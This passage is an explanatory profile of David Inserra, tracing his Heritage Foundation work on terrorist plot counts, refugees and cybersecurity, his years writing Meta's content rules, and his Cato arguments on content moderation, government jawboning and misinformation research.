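# David Inserra: His Career at Heritage, Meta and Cato, and His Case Against Regulating AI Speech

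## Career, publications and security work at the Heritage Foundation

David Inserra is a fellow for free expression and technology at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. He writes about what people may say online and who decides, including when an AI system generates the speech. Earlier, he helped write the speech rules at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Before that, he analysed terrorism, cybersecurity and immigration for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington.

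### Career and writing

Inserra has a bachelor's degree in government and economics from the College of William and Mary and a master's in public policy from George Mason University. He joined the Heritage Foundation in 2012, according to his biography on its site. His papers list him as a research associate in April 2015 and as a policy analyst for homeland security and cybersecurity by January 2016. According to his Cato Institute biography, he also spent four years on Meta's content policy teams, where he wrote and enforced the Community Standards, Meta's published rules on what users may post.

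Neither biography gives the dates when he left Heritage, joined Meta or joined Cato. His latest dated Heritage commentary, *Let's Be Thankful to All Those Working to Foil Terrorism* (2019), appeared on 22 July of that year, and an undated one about a plot in New York mentions charges of 30 August. The earliest dated record of him at Cato is a comment he wrote with his colleague Jennifer Huddleston to the Oversight Board, the body Meta set up to review some of its content decisions. The show notes to PodRocket's *Misinformation in the Age of AI*, a podcast episode with the two of them, date the comment to 25 October 2023. These dates allow for four years at Meta but don't establish when he started or left.

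Heritage and Cato both favor markets and small government. Libertarians usually apply these principles to more issues than conservatives do, including surveillance and immigration, which Inserra covered at Heritage. Heritage takes no government money, and individuals supplied three quarters of its income in 2014.

His later work concerns content moderation, the rules and practices an online service uses to decide what users may post and how widely to show each post. Section 230, a provision of a 1996 US statute, generally protects such a service from liability for its users' posts. For example, someone defamed in a Facebook post can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Facebook. This protection does not cover intellectual property claims. The First Amendment prohibits Congress, federal agencies and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies,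 so a company may delete a lawful post, much as a newspaper may decline to print a letter. The distinction between government and private action is less clear when officials pressure a company to delete a post.

At Heritage, he published mostly in the foundation's research papers and on its news platform, The Daily Signal. He also wrote for The Hill, The Washington Times, Fox News, The National Interest and War on the Rocks, a site on defence and foreign policy. At Cato, he has published mainly in the institute's papers and on its blog. Tech Policy Press, a site on technology policy, lists him as a contributor, and the Cato Podcast episode *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers* covers his advice for lawmakers.

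### Counting terrorist plots

Inserra's most visible job at Heritage was to keep a running list of Islamist terrorist plots against the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001. Heritage began the list in 2007 with 19 foiled plots, and the count had reached 40 a year before he arrived, in Carafano and Zuckerman's *40 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11* (2011).

In written testimony in September 2016, Inserra explained how Heritage's analysts used public records to choose which cases to include (U.S. House of Representatives, 2017). A case had to involve a threat directed at the US homeland, so going abroad to join a terrorist group did not qualify. The main motive also had to be a radical Islamist ideology that accepts violence as a way to achieve long-term goals such as imposing Islamic law.

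That leaves much to judgement. Inserra and Walters (2016, *80 Islamist Terrorist Plots*) waited months to list the July 2015 shooting that killed four Marines and a sailor in Chattanooga, adding it once the FBI's director had said that a foreign terrorist organisation's propaganda inspired the gunman. They moved faster on Omar Al Hardan, a Houston man charged with trying to support ISIS. A Homeland Security agent testified that Al Hardan wanted to bomb two shopping malls, and investigators found electronic components and soldering equipment at his house. An FBI official then said there was no active or planned plot. Inserra and Walters reported the contradiction but still counted the case as No. 79. No. 80 was the shooting of a Philadelphia police officer, who survived. They classed it as a successful attack while the investigation was still open.

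The January 2016 edition listed 80 plots and nine successful attacks. In 69 of the plots, the plotters included people who had radicalised inside the United States. Fifteen plots fell in 2015, more than in the previous three years combined. Inserra and Walters concluded that Washington should act more strongly against ISIS and al-Qaeda, keep its surveillance programmes, share more intelligence on fighters travelling to Syria and Iraq, and confine fusion centres (offices where federal and local agencies pool intelligence) to about 30 high-risk areas. The count is better evidence that action was urgent than that these particular measures would work. For example, the paper includes no figure for how many plots the surveillance programmes had helped to stop.

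Inserra gave Congress a fuller version on 14 September 2016, three months after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. He was one of four witnesses at a joint hearing on radicalisation held by two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee. The list now had 89 entries, 25 of them since the start of 2015. All 25 had a homegrown element, and at least 21 were linked to ISIS, if only by inspiration. Targets had spread beyond the corridor from New York to Washington, and public gatherings had overtaken military sites as the most common target. Law enforcement investigations had been instrumental in stopping 19 of the 25, at least 15 of them through stings and informants. Of the other six, five succeeded and one was stopped by security officers on the scene.

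Inserra's advice was cautious for a hearing held soon after the Orlando attack. "Too often there is rush to do something after a terrorist attack," he told the Heritage Foundation for *Three Heritage Experts Testify Before Congress in One Day* (2016). He thought travel bans on whole populations were ineffective, and he preferred better screening of individuals to new limits on guns. He also wanted the FBI to share more information with local police.

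In his written testimony, Inserra made two arguments relevant to his later work. He said government programmes against radicalisation should target terrorist activity as defined by statute and leave other public expression alone. He also doubted that the internet explained much radicalisation. To him, extremist material seemed to have the most influence where people on the ground were already drawing someone in, and elsewhere it appeared to stimulate "more interest than action". Another witness, Daveed Gartenstein-Ross of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thought social media played a much larger part. In the House Oversight Committee transcript (2017), he describes ISIS "virtual planners" abroad who helped attackers choose targets and timing. If online contact can replace a local cell, the case for removing extremist accounts is far stronger than if posts matter mainly to people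 whom a local circle has already recruited.

The sharpest dispute at the hearing was over the list's subject, Islamist terrorism. Richard Cohen, president of the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, cited research that attributed four times as many ideological homicide incidents between 1990 and 2014 to the far right as to extremists associated with al-Qaeda and related movements. He granted that Islamist attacks had killed far more people since the start of 2001. Gerald Connolly, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, called the exclusive focus on Muslim radicalisation "a great distortion". Inserra had written that Islamist terrorism was the only kind that amounted to a national security threat, but his list could not establish that because it included no other kind.

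Some of the trends were also weaker than they sounded. He told the subcommittees that the threat was getting deadlier, citing 68 deaths since the start of 2015, but 49 of those deaths were in Orlando. The surge in plots did not last. Inserra and O'Connor (2019), in *Terrorist Plotted Attack on Times Square Before Arrest*, put the total at 111 in June 2019, so the list had grown by 22 in the 33 months after the hearing, compared with 25 in the 20 months before it. The Anti-Defamation League's *Domestic Islamist Extremism 2019* shows much the same pattern, with arrests and plots fairly steady over ten years except for 2014 to 2016.

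Other counts use different criteria. START (2017), a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, found 121 jihadist-linked plots since the World Trade Center bombing of February 1993, 15 of them completely successful. The number of plots is also a poor guide to harm. RAND, a research institute, reported about 11 attackers or arrested plotters a year and fewer than 100 deaths over 15 years. Inserra himself told Congress that the odds of dying in a terrorist attack were roughly one in 22 million.

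The stings are the hardest cases to interpret, because each one that ends in an arrest can add an entry to the list, so the total rises with police effort as well as with terrorist intent. Inserra took the 15 stings as evidence that the method works. He may be right, but the list cannot show what those men would have done without an informant. It is much better evidence of where plotters came from. In 78 of the 89 cases at least one plotter was homegrown, and a few disputed entries like the Houston one would not change that.

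### Refugees, airports and the border

Homegrown radicalisation also complicated his view of refugees. Bucci and Inserra (2015), in *The Rising Tide of Migrants and Refugees*, urged due diligence as Syrians fled to Europe, yet Inserra, in *How the Refugee Vetting Process Works*, judged the checks on refugees more rigorous than those in most visa programmes. Enos, Inserra and Meservey (2017), in *The U.S. Refugee Admissions Program*, argued for keeping the programme but reforming it, because it helps allies and serves American interests. In a report that Fox News covered in *Terror related acts committed by refugees widespread according to new report*, he warned that vetting cannot catch the "1.5 generation", people who arrive with peaceful intentions and radicalise later. His views on enforcement were closer to the Trump administration's. In The Daily Signal he credited its deterrent measures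 with part of a fall in Border Patrol arrests, but said serious problems remained. Inserra (2017), in *Time to Privatize the TSA*, objected that the Transportation Security Administration both writes the airport screening rules and employs the screeners who must obey them. He wanted the agency to keep setting the rules and contractors to do the screening, as in Canada, where it costs about 15 per cent less per traveller. His evidence on cost was mixed, since the agency's own corrected comparison had found that private and federal screening in the US cost nearly the same. Proposals for private screening have continued since he left Heritage. PBS's *What to know about TSA Gold* describes a budget request for fiscal 2027 that would extend it to all small and non-hub airports.

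### Cybersecurity

Inserra wanted the government well equipped to fight terrorism, but he mostly opposed government mandates on cybersecurity. In *A Congressional Guide*, Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra (2013) opposed mandatory security standards for private companies, mainly because they thought regulation was too slow. They wrote that computing power doubles every 18 to 24 months, while a major regulation takes at least 24 to 36 months to write and implement, so it is out of date when it appears. They also argued that attackers can learn from a fixed standard exactly what they have to beat. The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, because processor speed is a poor measure of how fast good security practice changes. For example, installing software updates promptly remained sound advice through many such doublings.

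In the same paper, the three authors asked Congress to make software makers and internet providers liable for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable precautions. They preferred this to setting rules in advance. Courts would define "reasonable" over time, and insurers would price the risk and press their customers to reduce it.

Inserra pushed for information sharing longer than for any other reform. A company that discovers an attack holds data others could use, such as the code of a virus or the route the intruder took. It often withholds this data for fear that it will be used in a lawsuit or a regulator's case, or that a competitor will obtain it through a freedom-of-information request. *House Cyber Information Sharing Bills* (Inserra and Walters, 2015) compared two bills meant to remove that fear. One protected companies that shared in "good faith", a phrase Inserra and Walters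 thought trial lawyers could challenge. They preferred the other, which protected companies unless they committed gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Both bills required reasonable efforts to remove irrelevant personal information. Inserra and Walters accepted this requirement and recommended automated tools to meet it, but complained of duplicate privacy reports.

A civil libertarian would contest Inserra and Walters's position on government use of the data. The second bill let agencies use what they received only for cybersecurity, a standard the two called "wholly deficient". They would have allowed any use so long as one significant use was for cybersecurity, reasoning that threat data seldom concerns the content of emails and might help against other serious crimes. Their standard is still broad, since information that a company hands over to stop a hacker could end up supporting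 an unrelated investigation.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act at the end of 2015, and McDermott and Inserra (2016) welcomed it in *Why Cybersecurity Information Sharing Is a Positive Step for Online Security*. Andrea Castillo had argued against it in The Washington Times (2015) because agencies that could not protect their own systems would be gathering large data sets that hackers would find irresistible. Inserra shared her premise. The 2013 guide had cited at least 65 federal cybersecurity failures as a reason to keep government from setting standards for others, and it is not obvious why the same record should matter less when government holds the data. A decade later, in *Restoring America's Cyber Shield*, Tews (2025) called for the act's re-enactment after it became a bargaining chip in negotiations over a government shutdown.

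He went furthest in the direction of private action on "active cyber defense", the idea that a company under attack may do more than lock its doors. Rosenzweig, Bucci and Inserra (2017), in *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration*, sorted the techniques into three grades:

- Annoyance happens mostly on the defender's own network, for example with a decoy system that wastes the intruder's time. They would have made it plainly lawful for everyone.
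- Attribution means finding out who the intruder is, for example with a beacon hidden in a file that reports its location once stolen. They would have allowed it only to firms that the Department of Homeland Security had certified.
- Attack covers breaking into the hacker's machine to recover or destroy data. They would have left it to law enforcement, or to firms working closely with it.

They reached this scheme by comparing analogies. Letters of marque, the licences that once let private ships seize enemy property, would reward cyber looting. The law of piracy allows self-defence on board but lets only states pursue pirates. They preferred the analogy of a licensed security guard, and gave their guards no authority to "return fire".

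The paper discusses the obstacles openly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits unauthorised access to a protected computer, and the Justice Department warns that striking back can damage an innocent third party whose machine the hacker has hijacked. Congress could amend the American statute but not Germany's, which punishes unlawfully obtaining protected data with up to three years in prison. The three proposed that Washington shield certified firms from foreign prosecution, but conceded that this might be of little use to a company with an international presence. Large companies with the skill to try such methods tend to operate abroad, so the scheme would probably have helped specialist American security firms more than the multinationals that hackers rob.

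In March 2026 the Trump administration released a cybersecurity strategy that, as Lawfare reported, envisions private companies taking part in offensive operations against criminal, military and intelligence adversaries. Those operations include the kind of activity that Inserra and his co-authors had wanted to keep under law enforcement control.

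## Meta's speech rules and government pressure on platforms

### Four years on the policy team

Inserra recalled in *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics* (2025) that he started on Meta's content policy team the same day Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, praised free expression in an October 2019 speech at Georgetown University. According to his Cato Institute biography, Inserra worked mainly on the rules for hate speech, violent speech and restricted goods and services, such as guns and drugs. He also supported the Oversight Board.

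Meta's Oversight Board had 22 members when one of them, Kenji Yoshino, discussed its work in the National Constitution Center's *Meet the Facebook Supreme Court*. Users can appeal to the Board after losing an appeal to Meta. Its independence is limited because its decisions have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do, as *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* points out. One of its first members was John Samples, a vice president of the Cato Institute, which announced his appointment in *Cato Vice President Named to Facebook Oversight Board*.

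Inserra has said little about particular cases. The fullest account is in *Comments of David Inserra and Jennifer Huddleston*, submitted to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in May 2025. He says he was "constantly engaged in debates" over what to allow, and often worried that the policies under development undervalued social and political expression. He doesn't say which rules he wrote or which arguments he lost, so readers can't check from the submission how often his worry was justified.

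### The 2024 guide to content moderation

Inserra set out what he had learned in *A Guide to Content Moderation for Policymakers*, which the Cato Institute published on 21 May 2024. Its main lesson for lawmakers is that a speech rule has to work when software and thousands of reviewers apply it to billions of posts.

That requirement makes rules long. Facebook's content rules grew from 292 words in 2005 to 18,662 by the time he wrote, and reviewers at large companies also work from more detailed, unpublished guidance. A service usually has a basic standard for all posts and stricter ones for what it recommends or accepts as advertising. It also has many alternatives to deleting a post, such as putting a warning screen over it or showing it to fewer people.

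Inserra's best example of the difficulty of writing speech rules is the sentence "I might kill my ex". It could be a threat, a joke after a breakup or a reference to the SZA song "Kill Bill". A company that wants to protect jokes and songs has to define them clearly enough for reviewers to apply the rule consistently, and a person who means the threat can still claim to be joking or quoting a song. Companies may ban more than they would like because a broader ban is easier to enforce.

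Facebook removes so much content that mistakes are inevitable. Between April and June 2023, it took down over 115 million items, not counting spam and fake accounts. At that pace, even if 99.9 per cent of removals were correct, a hypothetical rate, Facebook would wrongly remove nearly half a million items a year. That estimate excludes threats that reviewers missed. The Oversight Board, the highest level of appeal, corrects few of these errors. It issued 75 decisions between the start of 2021 and January 2024.

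Inserra is less reliable on automation. He cites "proactive" removal rates of 99 per cent for some kinds of content and takes them to mean that no human was involved. Companies generally use the term for posts they found before a user reported them, and a person may still have decided to remove them. Inserra himself then explains that software often sends suspect posts to human reviewers.

He then separates three things that users tend to lump together as censorship: innocent mistakes by a reviewer or a program, decisions made from bias or under outside pressure, and correct applications of a rule the user dislikes. He thinks the last is common. For example, Meta's hate speech policy prohibited offers of services to change a person's sexual orientation, so a church that advertised a support group for that purpose could lose its post without any reviewer making an error. Inserra advises the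 church in that case to argue against the policy.

Inserra attributes the policies' lean towards removal partly to the economics of lobbying. Sugar growers win subsidies because each grower gains a lot and each shopper loses a little. Similarly, a group that campaigns against hateful posts gains from every new restriction, while the burden is spread over all users. Free speech groups mostly stayed out of discussions about the policies, and many organisations on the right stopped talking to the companies altogether. He adds that the staff are mostly progressive, have the job of keeping users safe, and get more credit for a new restriction than for leaving the rules alone. His evidence that politics affected decisions is thin, since donations and his own recollections show what employees believed but not how they decided cases. His point about credit is stronger because it would hold whatever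 the employees' politics.

Even so, Inserra does not call for a law. In his view, a company that chooses which posts to host is expressing itself, as a newspaper does when it picks opinion pieces or a bookseller does when she decides which books to display. He argues that the government can't choose the bookseller's books for her, even if she is biased. He applies this argument to laws from the left that aim to reduce hate speech and misinformation, and to laws from the right that aim to stop companies from removing conservative posts.

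Inserra cites New York's Online Hate Speech Law as one of his examples from the left. The law requires social media networks to publish a policy on "hateful conduct" and give users a way to report it. Inserra objects to governments defining such speech for companies at all, even though the law doesn't order anyone to delete a post. A federal judge had already blocked it in February 2023, holding that it probably compelled the platforms to speak.

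Texas Republicans passed a law in 2021 that forbids large platforms to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint. Inserra replies that ISIS, the Ku Klux Klan and people who promote anorexia all have viewpoints, so a company would have to host them or, to be safe, ban whole subjects. Those examples are harder to answer than his other one, child pornography, which weakens his argument because the law lets platforms remove illegal material.

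The Supreme Court considered the Texas law and a similar one from Florida in *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, six weeks after the guide appeared. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that Texas probably could not enforce its law against feeds like Facebook's, because compiling other people's speech under one's own standards is expression. This reasoning is close to Inserra's comparison with a bookseller. The majority did not decide whether it also applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do, with no standards of the company's own. The comparison fits such a feed poorly, because nobody picked its contents for their message.

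Inserra wants to give users more choice instead of regulating platforms. On Reddit, volunteers run their own communities under a few central rules. On Bluesky, users can subscribe to several labelling services and decide whether to hide, blur or flag what each one labels. He hopes that larger platforms will adopt similar controls, so that they have to remove fewer posts for everyone. He also thinks that banning people tends to harden their views and push them into more insular groups, and that recommendation algorithms do little to change political opinions. He had raised similar doubts about online radicalisation before Congress in 2016.

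One objection is that people stay on a big network because everyone else is there. Inserra answers that TikTok still grew, and that users moved to Parler, a service popular with conservatives, after larger platforms began to label or remove prominent accounts. But Parler went offline in January 2021 when Amazon stopped hosting it, so its users' freedom to leave Twitter depended on another large company's moderation decision.

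### Jawboning and *Murthy v. Missouri*

If moderation is a company's own speech, an official who bullies the company into changing it interferes with that speech. This kind of informal pressure is called jawboning, and it can be unconstitutional even without a statute or order. As Lakier (2026) explains in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, the Supreme Court established this more than six decades ago in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*, but lower courts have disagreed deeply about which official actions are unconstitutional.

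In 2022 Missouri and Louisiana, joined by five social media users, sued the Biden administration over its contacts with social media platforms, which the U.S. Supreme Court summarised in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). White House officials called on platforms, in public and in private, to do more about vaccine misinformation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts, and the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contacted the platforms about election claims. The plaintiffs said that this pressure had led the companies to suppress lawful speech. District judge Terry Doughty agreed and ordered officials to stop. In September 2023 an appeals court narrowed his order but, as The Washington Times (2023) reported, still found that the White House and the FBI had probably acted unconstitutionally.

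The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three on 26 June 2024. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case, so it did not decide whether the officials had broken the law. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict one of them in response to one of the officials they were suing.

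The plaintiffs failed to link the removal of their posts to government pressure. The platforms had begun restricting their COVID-19 posts before the contacts in question started, and had their own reasons for doing so. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence of past harm but couldn't show that it would recur, because the intense contacts of 2021 had largely subsided by the time she sued. It was also unclear whether a court order would help, since a company could keep a rule after the pressure that produced it had ended. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch.

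Inserra had expected the courts to be of limited use. In *Another court calls out government pressure on Big Tech*, written for the Washington Examiner after the appeals ruling, he noted that people rarely learn that an official asked a company to remove their post, so they don't know to sue. A ban on jawboning would be hard to draft. Doughty had prohibited ten kinds of activity, with eight exceptions, while the appeals court had prohibited only one, with no exceptions, and a law that was too broad might stop the police from reporting child pornography. Inserra preferred to make officials disclose every request to restrict protected speech and to penalize those who hid one. Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro had argued for disclosure in a Cato Institute paper (2023), partly because it avoids the need to define the prohibited conduct precisely.

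Inserra has gone further than the Supreme Court in describing what the officials did. After President Trump signed an order against federal censorship in January 2025, Inserra said in a Cato Institute statement that the earlier contacts, though "not always directly coercive", had "effectively forced" companies to censor. He was more careful in the FTC comment, where he and Huddleston wrote that the companies often resisted but in some cases felt they had little choice.

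The more careful version fits the evidence better. Bloomberg Government's *Zuckerberg Says White House 'Pressured' Meta to Pull Covid Posts* (2024) quotes a letter in which Zuckerberg told Congress that officials had "repeatedly pressured" his teams for months, but that the decision to remove content was Meta's. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *A Biden Administration Supreme Court Victory* treats the Supreme Court majority's remarks about independent judgement as a rebuttal of the whole censorship story. In *murthy v. missouri*, a collection of posts on his technology site Techdirt, Masnick calls the contacts reasonable and says that Doughty took quotations out of context. For instance, one official's angry email was about a fault that had stopped President Biden's Instagram account from gaining followers.

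Inserra's own guide also makes it somewhat harder to show that White House pressure caused Meta's rules, because it offers another possible explanation. He describes a policy staff that was inclined to remove content, rewarded for doing so and lobbied to remove more.

The lawsuit ended in March 2026, when the Trump administration agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* says the decree bars the surgeon general, the CDC and CISA from threatening social media companies with punishment unless they suppress protected speech. Middle Tennessee State University's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* adds that officials may still supply information and call posts wrong, as long as they make no threat in doing so. The decree protects only the plaintiffs and lasts ten years, as Cowboy State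 Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026) reported. It doesn't bind the White House, whose messages were at the centre of the case.

By then the complaints were about Republicans. Reason's *Two Senators Offer a Bipartisan Solution to Censorship by Proxy* (2026) cites Trump's demands that ABC punish the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. The AEI, a conservative think tank, reports that Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warned that companies could act on Kimmel or there would be "additional work" for his agency. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, compared Carr to a mobster. Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden then introduced the JAWBONE Act, which would let people sue over attempted coercion and make agencies log their contacts with broadcasters, online services and AI companies. A Cato Institute analysis welcomed the bill but argued that the public should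 see the messages themselves, rather than the summaries the bill would provide.

Inserra's proposed disclosure rule would have added nothing in the Kimmel case, because Carr made his threat in public. Disclosure works only against pressure that officials are ashamed of, and it relies on them to report themselves.

### The comment to the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC had asked the public for evidence of "technology platform censorship", including whether companies had been unfair, inconsistent or unclear. Inserra and Huddleston answered that a company keeps its First Amendment rights even if it has done all of this. A bookshop, for example, may hide its criteria, depart from its usual practice and favour one political party, and customers who object can complain or shop elsewhere.

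This is a better reply to the charge of bias than to the charge of deception. The bookshop in their example has published no criteria, whereas Meta's run to thousands of words. The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading commercial claims, so a regulator might still act against a company that advertised one policy and secretly followed another. Inserra and Huddleston treat even a breach of a platform's own public statements as part of its editorial freedom, and don't say where false advertising would begin.

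They also said that similar rules at different companies are not evidence of collusion. Firms that want the same users and advertisers will often copy one another. In one of their examples, Meta adopted a system that X, formerly Twitter, had tried first. Similar rules can also produce different results. For example, Facebook left up an altered video of Nancy Pelosi that YouTube removed. They argued that breaking up the large companies would leave smaller ones facing the same pressures with less money for moderation.

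### Meta changes its rules

Meta announced that decision on 7 January 2025. Until then, independent organisations had rated posts for accuracy, and Meta had labelled the false ones and shown them to fewer people. Meta replaced this programme in the United States with Community Notes, which users write and Meta publishes only if raters who usually disagree with each other find them helpful. The company also relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. For example, users could now call gay or transgender people mentally ill. Meta also limited its automated searches mostly to illegal content and the most serious violations.

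Inserra called it "a bold step towards enhancing free expression online" in a statement from the Cato Institute. He had argued in the guide that fact-checking had a built-in bias, because only organisations willing to see false posts suppressed would join. The partners were more varied than that suggests and included Check Your Fact, an arm of the conservative Daily Caller.

Inserra wanted Meta to go further, and in February he proposed changes meant to last after the political climate shifted. He asked the company to audit every policy, drop any rule that rested on a weak theory of how speech causes harm, and replace many removals with warning screens. He also wanted a team whose job was to defend users' speech, and pay and promotion that rewarded employees for protecting it. On hiring, he asked Meta to seek a full range of worldviews and, in the same passage, to staff its policy teams "to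 clearly favor free expression". These two aims conflict, because a team chosen for its support of free expression would be another monoculture.

Inserra granted that politics was part of the reason for Meta's changes, but pointed to the Georgetown speech as a sign that Zuckerberg meant them. Meta may also have acted out of fear of Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison during the 2024 campaign. When a reporter asked on the day of the announcement whether Meta was responding to his threats, Trump said "probably". Inserra had faulted the Biden administration for leaving companies to comply or face its "wrath". By that standard, Meta's new rules deserved the same suspicion as its old ones, even from someone who preferred them.

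The Oversight Board criticized the changes in April 2025, saying that Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", and had published nothing to show that it had first studied their effect on human rights. It asked the company to assess the consequences for groups such as immigrants and gay and transgender people, and to test whether Community Notes worked as well as fact-checking when false claims threatened public safety. In decisions released the same day, the Board upheld Meta's choice to leave up two videos critical of transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports, but overruled its choice to leave up three posts from the anti-immigrant riots in Britain in 2024.

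Early results partly supported both sides. In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half from the previous quarter, as Inserra had hoped. On Facebook, the share of views that went to bullying and harassment rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, and the share for violent and graphic content rose to about 0.09 per cent. Community Notes started slowly. By September 2025, users had written about 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6 per cent of them, or roughly 900 across three services with billions of users.

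All these figures come from Meta. Those on harmful content are also hard to compare before and after the rule change, because Meta counts only posts that break its current rules. An insult that it removed in December 2024 but allowed in January 2025 is no longer counted, however many people see it.

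## The 2025 paper on misinformation and its critics

In *The Misleading Panic over Misinformation*, which the Cato Institute published on 26 June 2025, Inserra begins by arguing that the term "misinformation" has no clear meaning. Any count of misinformation depends on how it is defined, as do Meta's figures for harmful posts. He also argues that people see little misinformation and are less gullible than experts assume, that surveys exaggerate how many hold false beliefs, and that such beliefs seldom change behaviour. He says the alarm resembles earlier panics about new ways of communicating.

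Alarm about misinformation is widespread among leaders. Inserra cites a 2024 risk ranking by the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting. The ranking put AI-powered misinformation first among threats for the next two years, ahead of war. In the 2026 ranking, misinformation came second over two years and fourth over ten, as Elsner (2026) reported in *These are the top 10 risks in 2026*. The Forum surveys over 1,300 leaders, so its ranking measures what worries them, not how much damage misinformation does. Only 7 per cent chose it as the top risk for 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

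### What counts as misinformation

Most definitions of misinformation cover information that is false or misleading, and reserve "disinformation" for cases where someone means to deceive. Inserra accepts "false" as a criterion, since nobody needs a panel of experts to reject the claim that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips. He objects to "misleading" because every article or argument leaves something out, and people disagree about which omissions matter.

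One of his examples is the line "He got the COVID-19 vaccine then died 48 hours later—coincidence?" Both facts may be true, and the rest is a question rather than a claim. Anyone who calls the line misinformation is judging what readers will infer from it.

But that inference can be tested. In a country where about one person in a hundred dies each year, roughly 5,000 of every 100 million people will die in any 48 hours, vaccinated or not. If deaths after vaccination don't exceed that rate, the line is misleading, and that judgment has little to do with taste. Another of his examples, the claim that COVID-19 justified long school closures, depends partly on how one weighs children's education against other people's health, which death rates can't settle. Inserra treats the two as the same kind of problem. Jevin West, a computational social scientist at the University of Washington, defends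 the broader definition in an article on the Pulitzer Center's site, arguing that a statement can be true and still completely misleading.

Inserra's argument is stronger when he shows experts misapplying their own labels. In 2017 a project called Hamilton 68 claimed to have found more than 600 Twitter accounts linked to Russian influence operations, and hundreds of news stories cited it. Twitter's staff examined the accounts and found them "neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots".

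### How much of it people see

Inserra's main figure for exposure to fake news is its share of the average American's media diet, about 0.15 per cent. Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) calculated it in *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem*. They combined national panels that recorded what Americans watched on television and did on computers and phones from 2016 to 2018. They counted time on 98 websites as fake news consumption. Researchers, fact-checkers and journalists had identified these sites as deceptive, low in quality or extremely partisan. Americans spent about 460 minutes a day on all media, so 0.15 per cent was around 40 seconds.

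This is strong evidence that fake news sites took up very little of the average person's day, especially since the list included partisan outlets such as Breitbart as well as outright frauds. But Inserra's claim that misinformation is rare relies on the judgement of fact-checkers and researchers whose labels he distrusts elsewhere, and he can't support it if misinformation is too subjective to study.

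An average can also hide heavy use by a few people. If 1 per cent of adults had done all the viewing, each would have spent more than an hour a day on these sites. But in the desktop panel, about 2 per cent of people consumed more fake news than mainstream news, and only 0.7 per cent did so while spending at least a minute a day on it. Inserra accepts that exposure is concentrated, and finds this reassuring because the people concerned were already inclined to believe what they read. By contrast, he wanted strong action on terrorism despite the tiny odds of dying in an attack, because a handful of people can do great harm. The misinformation paper includes such a case, in which an armed man went to a Washington pizza restaurant because of an online rumour that it trafficked children.

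The figure also leaves out much of what people mean by misinformation, including most false claims that users type into a post without a link and most misleading reports by reputable outlets. Allen and colleagues warned that their results did not mean fake news was unworthy of attention, and suspected that ordinary news, or avoiding news altogether, did as much to leave the public misinformed. The 0.15 per cent is therefore a reply to people who fear fake news sites, but not to those who use the broad definition of misinformation, which Inserra himself says is the common one. The data also end before the pandemic and before anyone could produce convincing text and images cheaply with AI.

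Another difficulty, which Berger (2024) raised in response to a similar argument by other writers, is that politicians and journalists may be the most important consumers of online misinformation because they rebroadcast it. The average counts a television producer's 40 seconds the same as anyone else's, even though the producer can pass a falsehood on to millions of viewers.

### How readily people believe it

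Inserra argues that people are fairly sceptical online, and that they often share a false story to mock it or to show which side they are on. The best support for this is Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025), which pooled 67 experimental papers. In these, 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of real news items. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They also erred slightly more by doubting true stories than by believing false ones.

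The second result depends on which headlines the researchers chose. Most of them used false stories that fact-checkers had already picked out, which may be unusually easy to spot. In three American papers, with 10,170 participants, researchers took headlines from news outlets as they appeared. Those participants were worse at telling true headlines from false ones and leaned towards believing them. Pfänder and Altay acknowledge that being asked to judge accuracy probably makes people more careful than they are when scrolling. Altay also co-wrote the review that Inserra used as his starting point on these questions, so the two sources are not fully independent.

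Doing well in such tests doesn't guarantee that people choose reliable news either. The Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* describes an analysis of 31 American studies in which older adults were better at distinguishing true from false news. Yet Allen and colleagues found that older Americans spent more time on fake news than younger ones. Repetition may also make people less sceptical. Experiments over four decades suggest that people rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) reviewed this research in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, which covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants.

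Inserra next criticizes surveys that find large numbers of people holding a false belief. He cites a review of 180 media polls, over 90 per cent of which lacked a clear "don't know" or "not sure" option. People who had never thought about the question had to guess, and pollsters counted their wrong guesses as beliefs. The reviewers also found that wrong answers rose from 16 to 25 per cent when a poll encouraged guessing and offered no "don't know" option, and that only 5 per cent of people gave a wrong answer with confidence.

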